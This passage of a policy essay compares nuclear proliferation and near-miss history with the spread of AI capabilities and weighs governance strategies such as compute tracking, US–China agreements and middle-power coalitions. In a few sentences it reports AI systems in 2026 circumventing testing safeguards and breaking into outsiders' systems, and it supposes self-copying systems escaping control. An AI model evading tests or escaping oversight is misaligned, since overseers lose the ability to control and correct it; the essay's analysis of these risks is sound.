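India's use of air power has escalated over three crises with Pakistan. Its aircraft stayed on their own side of the Line of Control in 1999, bombed one site in Pakistan in 2019 and struck military bases there in 2025. Each crisis that ends without nuclear use may make both governments more confident that they can control the next one. But Pakistan could mistake a conventional attack on such a base for an attempt to destroy its nuclear weapons, and might then feel it had to use them quickly.

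### The Khan network and North Korea

Later nuclear states have also helped others to arm. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan, where he ran the enrichment programme. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Investigators exposed the network after seizing a shipment of parts bound for Libya in October 2003, and Khan confessed on television the following February.

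Libya had also bought a Chinese bomb design. Pakistan had probably received it from China, whose own nuclear programme had begun with Soviet help. The knowledge had therefore passed from a superpower through two later nuclear states to Libya, and neither superpower had chosen the final buyer.

North Korea tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017. SIPRI thinks the country has enough material for at least 30 warheads beyond the 60 or so it has assembled. American intelligence concluded that North Korea had also helped Syria build a reactor, which Israel destroyed in 2007. There is no well-documented case of North Korea nearly using a nuclear weapon, though outsiders would be unlikely to know of one.

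### How many people a nuclear war could kill

In 2022 a team of climate and food scientists estimated that more than 2 billion people could starve to death after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests.

| War | Weapons used | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
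|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| US–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The figure of 2 billion depends on the larger India–Pakistan scenarios. The two countries have only about 360 warheads today, and most are probably much smaller than 100 kilotons. The American National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review of this research requested by Congress, suggests that a country at war would use about half its arsenal. For India and Pakistan, that would be about 180 warheads, which at 15 kilotons each would fall between the first two rows of the table.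 The American and Russian scenario is closer to that assumption, because its 4,400 warheads are 54% of their combined stockpile.

The famine figures also assume that countries stop trading food, and that each gives as many of its people as possible just enough to live on while the rest get nothing. If people shared food equally, wasted none and ate the crops now fed to animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Governments would probably not cooperate that well after a nuclear war, but the gap between these two cases shows how much the death toll depends on what they do.

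### The dispute over soot

All the famine estimates depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above the weather. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. Because soot is dark, it absorbs sunlight, heats the air around it and rises further.

*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares two studies of a war in which each side explodes fifty 15-kiloton bombs. Both studies used the same climate model. Mills and colleagues, from universities and a civilian research centre, placed 5 million tonnes of soot in the model at heights of about 9 to 13.5 kilometres. Most of it reached the stratosphere within weeks, and the model produced the coldest average surface temperatures in a thousand years. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*,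 from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, instead simulated the fires and got about 3.7 million tonnes of soot. Most of that stayed below nine kilometres, where rain removed 78% of it within two months. The effect on the climate was small and lasted only a few years.

The height of the soot explains more of the disagreement than the amount does. When the Los Alamos team ran the climate model with the soot at the height Mills and colleagues had used, they also found cooling that lasted a decade or longer.

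How high the smoke rises depends largely on whether the fires merge into a firestorm, a single huge column of rising hot air. According to Hess, a firestorm needs at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre. The Los Alamos team based its simulated city on a suburb of Atlanta, and critics calculated that this city contained only about 9 kilograms per square metre. They also objected that the team simulated only 40 minutes of fire, in dry air, and left out the heat that clouds release as they form, which can lift smoke higher.

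In its *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team reported new simulations with more fuel and agreed that the effect of clouds needed more research. But it argued that a firestorm was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because most buildings there are concrete, which would collapse over much of the fuel and cut off its oxygen. The team also pointed out that it had overestimated the soot by assuming that all the fuel became soot.

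A third model, in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), produced both results. It showed no global effect if the fires burned 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre. If they burned 160 kilograms per square metre and a hundred firestorms occurred at once, the Earth cooled for about four years, rather than the 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that university scientists have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have played it down. This is a reason for caution about both groups, but it doesn't show which is right. The third model, from Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, still produced cooling when there was enough fuel. The National Academies did not choose between the teams and listed fires and their emissions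 among the largest uncertainties. A United Nations panel expects to report in 2027.

Newer research makes the same assumptions. For example, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) predicts thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia after an India–Pakistan war, but it assumes that the war would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere.

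If the sceptics are right, a war between India and Pakistan would do much less harm to the rest of the world. It would still be a catastrophe by the definition used here, because even the smallest war in the table would directly kill 27 million people.

### How often each state came close

The two superpowers have had nuclear weapons longer than any other state, so they have had more time to come close to using them. For each state, the next table divides the number of incidents listed by Lewis and colleagues by the number of years the state had possessed nuclear weapons when the list appeared in 2014. An incident that involved two states counts once for each. The table leaves out South Africa, which built six bombs and later dismantled them.

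| State | Armed since | Years to 2014 | Close calls | Close calls per 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 69 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Soviet Union and Russia | 1949 | 65 | 6 | 9.2 |
| Britain | 1952 | 62 | 1 | 1.6 |
| France | 1960 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 1964 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Israel | about 1967 | 47 | 1 | 2.1 |
| India | 1998 | 16 | 2 | 12.5 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 16 | 2 | 12.5 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

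The two superpowers together had 7.5 close calls per 100 state-years, and the seven later states had 2.4. The later states differ so much that their average means little. India and Pakistan have the highest rates in the table, but India's falls to 5 if one counts from its first test in 1974, and Pakistan's falls to about 7 if one counts from about 1987, when it could probably have assembled a bomb.

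Most close calls come from a hostile relationship between two states, so it may make more sense to count them by rivalry. The American–Soviet rivalry produced nine incidents in the 65 years after both sides had nuclear weapons, or one every seven years. India and Pakistan produced two in 16 years, or one every eight. These rates are almost identical, but with only two incidents, the true rate for India and Pakistan could be several times higher or lower. Extending their count to include the crises of 2019 and 2025 would raise their rate to one every seven years.

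A country's share of the world's warheads is a very poor guide to how often it comes close to using one. Over those 65 years, the superpowers had very roughly 30,000 warheads between them on average, and India and Pakistan had perhaps 100. Per warhead, India and Pakistan had a few hundred times as many close calls as the superpowers.

Most of the expected deaths still come from the superpowers. Suppose that every close call had the same chance of turning into a full war, with the famine deaths in the earlier table. The nine superpower incidents would then account for 91 to 99% of the expected deaths, and the two between India and Pakistan for the rest. If any war that kills millions counts equally, the share of India and Pakistan rises to two in eleven, or 18%. It is higher still for recent decades, because none of the superpower incidents on the list happened after 1995. (American officials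 did fear that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine in late 2022.)

### What secrecy does to the count

Lewis and colleagues warn that the lack of known incidents in China and North Korea does not mean there were none. Aghlani, in an article also called *Too Close for Comfort*, thinks governments probably keep other cases secret to avoid embarrassment and protect their launch plans.

Even an incident during the most closely studied crisis of the Cold War can stay secret for decades. Soviet submarine commanders tried for almost 40 years to suppress the story of B-59. According to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), American intelligence also never detected the Soviet nuclear warheads in Cuba while they were there.

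The United States has opened many of its archives, and the Soviet collapse exposed many Soviet secrets, but China has had no similar opening. If China had close calls at the American rate, it would have had about 2.9 in 50 years. If only one in five of those became public, there would be a 56% chance that none would be known. The lack of known Chinese close calls is therefore almost no evidence that China was more careful than the United States.

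Secrecy also makes recent years look safer than they were, because officials often reveal incidents only after they retire. This problem affects every state and may get worse, since Britain and France have both stopped publishing the size of their arsenals.

### Sagan and Waltz

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995), the American political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan debated whether more nuclear states might make war less likely. Waltz defended his view that they might, because states would fear retaliation. He also argued that a small arsenal would be easier to guard than a huge one.

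Sagan replied that organisations, not only rational leaders, control nuclear weapons. Military officers may favour attacking a rival before it is ready, follow routines that make no sense in a crisis, and hide mistakes to protect their careers. They may also fail to build forces that can survive a first strike, without which deterrence is unreliable. Accidents will happen even in well-run organisations, because complicated systems fail in ways that nobody foresees.

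Sagan and Waltz both saw the Kargil war as support for their views. Sagan argued that nuclear weapons had not prevented the war and may have encouraged it, because Pakistani generals thought their new arsenal would stop India from retaliating fully. Waltz argued that the weapons had kept the fighting small. These readings are compatible, since nuclear weapons may make large wars less likely and small ones more likely, an idea known as the stability–instability paradox. Whether that is better overall depends on how often small wars get out of control, and there have been too few crises to tell.

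The false alarms support Sagan more clearly, but most of them happened in the United States and the Soviet Union, which had the most experience and spent the most on safety. They are evidence that every nuclear state has accidents, but not that new nuclear states are especially reckless.

How much danger another nuclear state adds also depends on its enemies. The nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, but only a few of those pairs are hostile enough to fight. A nuclear-armed Norway would add nine pairs but hardly any danger. Pakistan added a very dangerous pair because of its conflict with India.

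### Scarce material and copyable files

Nuclear weapons differ from AI first in the materials they require. A simple bomb needs about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium, and producing either takes large, expensive plants. Libya had a bomb design and thousands of centrifuge parts, but it never produced highly enriched uranium. This bottleneck is a large part of why only nine states have nuclear weapons after 81 years. An AI model is a file, and 16 chips may be enough to run a good one, so the slow spread of nuclear weapons is no reason to expect AI capabilities to spread slowly. The nuclear record is more relevant to frontier training, which still needs scarce chips, and to biological weapons, which still need laboratories and skilled people.

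Despite this difference, the lesson of the Khan network applies to AI and matters more there. Once a capability has a second owner, the first no longer controls where it goes next. Khan needed factories, ships and middlemen to supply three countries over some fifteen years, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can give them to any number of others in an afternoon and still keep a copy.

### Visible tests and hidden use

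Seismometers around the world detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, so other governments knew roughly how powerful the weapons were and could respond with sanctions, missile defences and threats. A state that runs a downloaded model on its own servers gives no such signal. Its neighbours may not learn that it is using the model for weapons research until it has a weapon or something goes wrong.

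Nuclear weapons were not always visible, as the warheads in Cuba showed, and Israel has never admitted to having any. If governments could hide close calls with weapons that register on seismometers and need guarded bunkers, they can hide the misuse of software much more easily. A clean public record is therefore even weaker evidence of safety for AI than for China's nuclear forces.

### Large arsenals and single-use capabilities

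The superpowers' large arsenals are the main reason a war between them would be worse than any other. In the famine model, 4,400 large weapons kill 13 times as many people directly as 100 small ones. Some uses of AI, such as drone warfare or a hacking campaign against a whole country, also depend on scale, and the leaders' advantage in compute should matter similarly there.

A contagious pathogen is different because it multiplies by itself. A state would need to make and release it only once, and a second state with a thousand times as much compute could not necessarily make a deadlier one. The superpowers' 91 to 99% share of expected nuclear deaths therefore can't be applied to biological weapons made with AI's help. As with nuclear weapons, though, a state can be far behind the leader and still be able to cause a catastrophe. India and Pakistan together have less than 4% of the world's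 stockpiled warheads, but they could kill tens of millions of people with a fraction of their arsenals.

### Local accidents and spreading ones

In January 1966 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the village and its fields. American troops removed about 1,400 tonnes of soil, but the contamination stayed near the village. A nuclear accident or false alarm can become a global catastrophe only if somebody responds by launching weapons, which gave Arkhipov and Petrov a last chance to prevent one.

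A leaked virus spreads without anyone deciding that it should, and an AI system that could copy itself to new computers might do the same. A cautious officer might have no chance to intervene. The superpowers survived at least nine nuclear close calls, but that record would be much less reassuring if each one had been a leak.

Sagan's point that well-run organisations also have accidents still holds despite this difference. It applies to frontier AI companies, whose models broke into outsiders' systems in 2026 even though the companies had large safety teams. It also applies to every state that works with a dangerous pathogen or runs an AI system capable of escaping, including states with no adversary, such as Norway.

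## Where to spend effort on AI safety governance

Proponents of the marginality argument conclude that effort on AI safety governance should go to the United States and China. Whether that is good advice depends on how much of the risk comes from each country, how hard each part of the risk is to reduce, and how many people are already working on it.

### Share of risk and return on effort

According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk, advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood and impact, then divide their effort in proportion to the expected harm. That is a reasonable default for an organisation that doesn't know how much work it takes to reduce each risk. If it does know, it should put each additional unit of work where it would remove the most risk.

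Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the two leaders cause about 4 percentage points of risk a year and that Russia, Iran and North Korea add 0.3. A funder has ten units of money to spend. Each unit spent on the three followers halves the remaining risk from them, but work on the leaders is harder, so each unit spent there removes only 2% of what remains.

The first unit of funding would remove 0.15 points of risk if spent on the followers and 0.08 if spent on the leaders, so it should go to the followers. A second unit on the followers would remove only 0.075 points, so the next four should go to the leaders. After that, another unit on the leaders would remove just under 0.074 points, so the followers should get one more. The remaining four should go to the leaders. The followers cause 7% of the risk but get a fifth of the budget, including the first unit. This split removes 0.82 points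 of risk, compared with 0.73 if the funder spends everything on the leaders.

The ISO rule would give the followers 7% of the budget and remove 0.80 points, which is nearly as good. The rule does worse when work on a risk is very hard or other people have already done it. If someone else had already spent three units on the followers, the next unit would remove only 0.02 points, and the funder should spend all ten of its units on the leaders. If work on the followers were as hard as work on the leaders, the funder should spend about 128 units on the leaders before giving the followers anything.

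These numbers are invented, but they show that a country's small share of the risk is not enough to justify ignoring it. Proponents would also have to show that there is no useful work left there that would take little effort.

There is little evidence on how hard each risk is to reduce. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. With pragmatic safeguards, five did, including dangerous capabilities and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. The experts counted losses of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, which is a low threshold. If the experts are right, two of the risks that matter most here are also among the hardest to reduce.

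### Where harm arises and where governments can prevent it

Governance work in other countries can reduce the risk from North Korea. Developers and governments in the frontier states decide whether to publish a model's weights and how well to guard the ones they keep private. Together with a few supplier countries, they also decide who can buy advanced chips. These decisions limit what every mid-tier state can do.

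Withholding model weights could delay a state with 1,000 chips by roughly 10 to 22 months. The state would probably need 18 to 24 months to train an equivalent model, whereas it now waits only two to eight months for one it can download. The delay would be shorter if the state stole the model or trained its own on the model's answers, and there would be hardly any delay if another developer published a similar model.

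Other protections have to work wherever an attack might begin or cause harm. Companies that make synthetic DNA need to screen their orders, because an attacker refused by one supplier will look for another that does not check. Doctors need to recognise an unusual outbreak wherever it starts. Hospitals and power companies need to install security updates and be able to restore their systems after a cyberattack.

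Withholding a capability protects everyone at once, but only until someone else develops it. Systems that clean indoor air and well-run disease laboratories take years to build, but they keep working after the capability has spread.

The same experts judged that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to AI risks, and that developers, governments and regulators were the most responsible for reducing them. A frontier company that publishes a dangerous model therefore suffers only part of the harm if something goes wrong. This gives other countries a good reason to press the leaders, even if those countries can do little about the frontier themselves.

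### A US–China agreement or domestic regulation

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would reduce the risk at its largest source. Each government would limit what its own developers could train or release, and check that the other did the same. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that allow for verification, reporting and independent audits. Domestic regulation would let either country impose similar limits without waiting for the other.

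Both approaches rely on the first premise, that only two countries can build frontier systems, and on the fifth, that loss of control starts with those systems. If the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, an agreement between two countries works only until a third country reaches that level. Scher and colleagues' estimates of how fast others would catch up suggest that an agreement would work for a couple of years, and American regulation alone for about six months.

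Getting the US and Chinese governments to trust each other may be the hardest part. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) describes military AI as a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, an agreement would need penalties as well as verification. If the situation is instead a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman describe it, verification might be enough.

Whichever description is right, official talks have made little progress. Franklin (2026) writes that the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little, and had held no formal follow-up by February 2026. Seeking an agreement is therefore like working on the leaders in the numerical example, because there is a great deal of risk to remove but progress is slow.

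### Deterrence between superpowers and denial to others

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect the superpowers to restrain each other even without an agreement. As Delaney summarises their reasoning in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a great power would fear for its survival if a rival were about to build superintelligence alone, so it would stop the project with cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. Each side knows the other would do this, so neither tries to build superintelligence alone.

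Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They combine it with nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states. The superpowers would also use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

The deterrence half depends on the fourth premise, that fear restrains governments, but applies it to the states leading in AI. It also undermines the claim that other states are marginal, since a state can sabotage a data centre without having frontier AI. If the threat of sabotage keeps the superpowers from racing, Russia can make that threat too.

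Nonproliferation would make the second premise true by policy, because capabilities would no longer reach other states in time to matter. Capabilities now reach them in time, mostly through models that Chinese companies publish. The United States therefore can't keep models from rogue states without China's help, and it would have to get that help while each side was preparing to attack the other's data centres. This is possible, since Washington and Moscow worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons while aiming thousands of missiles at each other.

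Knowing when to attack is a more serious problem. A missile launch is visible from space, but a breakthrough in algorithms may leave no sign outside the company that made it. If AI research sped up tenfold, a rival could have only months to notice, decide and act. It might wait too long, or it might attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence and start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent. Nuclear false alarms ended within minutes or hours, when someone checked another source, but a government that misjudged a rival's AI project might have no comparable source to check.

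### Tracking compute before it spreads

Barnett is more concerned with keeping governments able to restrict AI later than with restricting it now. The plan builds on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes the compute limit less effective, and let other countries verify all of this. People could keep using existing models.

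The plan focuses on training because training takes far more chips than running a model, which makes it much easier to find. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

The plan could still work with what Barnett calls a "small number" of non-complying states, which others might manage through diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force. Barnett doesn't give a figure, but the amount of untracked hardware these states have probably matters more than how many of them there are. One non-complying state with the 7,984 chips in the Indian shipment to Russia would be a bigger problem than twenty with 100 chips each.

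Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint, and rates how easily they could reverse each one. Five are almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Six are difficult to reverse, such as losing track of chips. Four are reversible, including a state's refusal to accept inspections. These ratings are a useful addition to the allocation method because delay does more harm where the damage is permanent. A government could reasonably spend money on tracking chips this year and deal with a hostile state's refusal of inspections later.

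The plan depends on the first premise remaining true, and Barnett wants policy to keep it true. Governments would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, and small buyers would rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips. The plan also assumes that the United States and China could each bring their allies into an agreement. Barnett sees a more multipolar world as a threat because there would be more independent governments to persuade. This view conflicts with strategies to make middle powers more independent.

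Barnett's definition of danger, however, includes any model that can substantially help to develop a more harmful one. METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI, so the leading models may already meet that definition. If open-weight models do too, governments would have to monitor the small clusters that the plan was meant to leave alone. Barnett acknowledges that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and therefore recommends acting early, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to show that there is still time.

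### Coalitions of middle powers

Capri notes that the United States and China had 61% of the world's AI talent and more than 70% of AI investment in 2025, and thinks both have put their own interests ahead of safety. Capri therefore gives responsibility to a "reluctant coalition" of European countries, Australia, Canada and Japan. They would set up shared rules and evaluations, perhaps through an institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments jointly fund.

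Franklin suggests that such a coalition could influence the leaders by making safety requirements mandatory for every model in its members' territory, so that companies would have to comply or lose the market. Its members could also act as go-betweens with China, which may trust European governments more now that they are less close to Washington. If China accepted some limits, supporters of safety in the United States could more easily argue that limits would not mean losing to China.

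*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, offers middle powers four strategies: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several sources. All four could give a country more control over the AI it uses, but they would affect catastrophic risk differently. A specialised supplier might be able to slow an AI race, and could use its chips to negotiate access to frontier models. A country that hedges with Chinese open-weight models gains some independence but does not reduce catastrophic risk.

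This strategy accepts the first premise but denies that it makes everyone else marginal. Its weakness is that the United States may ignore the coalition, as Franklin concedes. Capri adds that most of these countries run their critical infrastructure on American technology, so they would be regulating companies they can't easily do without. Control over access to their markets also gives them little influence over models that a company uses only internally, which may carry the greatest risk of loss of control. Alex Karp, who runs the American defence software company Palantir, rejects the approach altogether. According to Capri, he thinks AI safety means that America and its allies win.

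### Resilience in every country

Advocates of resilience would use the adaptation buffer to build defences that work regardless of who attacks. Of the five premises, this strategy depends only on the third, that defenders can contain dangerous capabilities. It is most valuable if the second and fourth are false, because dangerous models will then spread to people who aren't deterred by threats.

Resilience also requires no agreement between rivals, so work on it can start at once, and early spending in neglected countries may remove a lot of risk. But resilience would do little against a superintelligent system that could overwhelm every defence, and biological defences might come too late to stop a fast-spreading pathogen. Countries that can't afford these defences would also need someone else to pay for them.

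| Strategy | How it reduces risk | What it depends on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement or domestic regulation | Limits training and release at the largest source | Premises 1 and 5 | Mistrust, and other developers catching up |
| Deterrence and denial | Threatens dangerous projects and withholds chips and models from rogue actors | Premises 1, 4 and 5, and policy that makes premise 2 true | Nobody may know when to attack |
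| Tracking compute | Preserves the option of stopping large training runs | Premise 1, and no dangerous model having spread yet | It may already be too late |
| Middle-power coalition | Uses markets and diplomacy to influence the leaders | The leaders needing the coalition's markets, supplies or approval | The United States may ignore it |
| Resilience | Limits the harm from attacks and accidents | Premise 3 | Weak protection against fast pandemics and superintelligence |

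### The American rule on remote access

For years, American export controls had a large gap. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, the government had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, so embargoed companies could rent chips they could not buy.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. The Commerce Department bureau that issued it says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip sales (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies based in countries under an American arms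 embargo. Those countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is far too few for a frontier training run, but at 40% of peak speed they could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in just under five months. They could also run 47 copies of a model as large as GLM-5.3.

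The rule therefore supports the first premise but offers very little support for the second. A weapons programme that needs a few copies of a downloaded model can rent enough chips and stay well under the limit. A larger customer could divide its work among unconnected data centres, since the limit applies to each data centre or linked group. It could also rent through a front company, since a supplier needs a licence only if it knows who will use the chips.

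The rule may affect mid-tier states more through its effect on China. If it leaves Chinese developers with less compute, their open-weight models may fall further behind, along with everyone who relies on them. But it might also make Beijing less willing to agree to mutual limits, which a US–China agreement and Barnett's plan both require.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of concern that buyers there will pass them on. India, the source of the best-documented shipment to Russia, is not one of the five. Many transactions with American-owned buyers are exempt, which fits Barnett's advice to keep chips with large, traceable operators.

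The rule also formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had already stopped enforcing. The cancelled parts include the export category for the weights of certain AI models. The government has therefore tightened its control of chips but given up a legal tool for controlling models, which are far easier to move.

### Declarations and proposed frameworks

Governments outside the leading pair launched several initiatives in autumn 2026. On 21 September, Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which warned that capable AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. *World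 leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) adds that they wanted shared incident reporting. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a Future of Life Institute statement, Aguirre (2026) welcomed such calls but said the situation needed practical solutions.

The Paris Call followed on 9 November. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists the first signatories as six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day, when the Dutch government published the text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*. The list in the Dutch version does not include the United States, China, Google, Meta or any Chinese company.

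Some of the declaration's commitments are concrete. Developers promise to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, when some of the 2026 incidents occurred. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format. The text is much weaker on the spread of models. Developers only "acknowledge the risk" that users will remove safeguards, and the companies behind the best open-weight models have not signed the declaration. Governments and companies will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak to be effective.

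The declaration does not mention chips, although companies in two of its signatories, the Netherlands and Japan, control important steps in chip production. That control is the strongest leverage the signatories have over the frontier states.

Britain wants to take AI governance to the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported the plan after the Paris meeting, and the Prime Minister's Office gave details on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The proposed Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. A week before that announcement, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) that António Guterres wanted a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight.

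These proposals would reach countries that the Paris Call does not. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, though not Iran or North Korea, and the UN includes all five. But a larger group is harder to unite. If each member independently had a 5% chance of refusing to sign, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 10% with two members, 66% with the G20's 21, and over 99% with the UN's 193. A framework could go ahead without everyone, but if the United States or China refused, the rest could set few limits on frontier AI. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to meet his deadline.

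The September call asked for several of the same things two months before the Manchester proposal. Another general declaration would probably reduce risk very little, because so many governments are already working on one. Fewer seem to be working on the details that would make the existing promises useful, such as what counts as a serious incident, who must hear about it and how quickly.

### States that had no part in making the rules

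States that have no say in the rules also have less reason to follow them. Brazil and Indonesia did not choose the American restrictions on their chip imports, and may respond by buying from China. Russia, Iran and North Korea would have even less reason to respect limits their enemies wrote.

The 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty provides evidence on both sides. It allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons and asked everyone else to give them up. India called this discriminatory and never joined. Pakistan and Israel never joined either, and North Korea withdrew in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons. Yet around 190 countries did join, and most have never tried to build a bomb. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise to negotiate disarmament, which the nuclear states have kept poorly. Unequal rules can therefore last if the countries they bind get something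 in return. But four holdouts may be too many for AI, because any one could publish a dangerous model for anyone to copy.

Excluding a state matters more when a measure needs its cooperation. A chip embargo does not, and it will work as long as the target has no good alternative supplier. China is not yet much of an alternative, because it is short of chips itself. Inspections, outbreak reports and warnings about escaped systems work only if the government concerned takes part.

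If every state had a say in everything, Russia could delay or weaken limits on frontier AI, and detailed discussion of dangerous capabilities might teach some participants what to look for. A better arrangement would let a small group negotiate limits on training and release while a much larger one ran incident reporting and disease surveillance. Poorer and hostile states would need a practical reason to join the larger group, such as early access to software fixes, tests for new diseases and vaccine designs. North Korea, for example, might report an outbreak to get a vaccine, though it is unlikely to do so out of respect for a declaration it had no part in.
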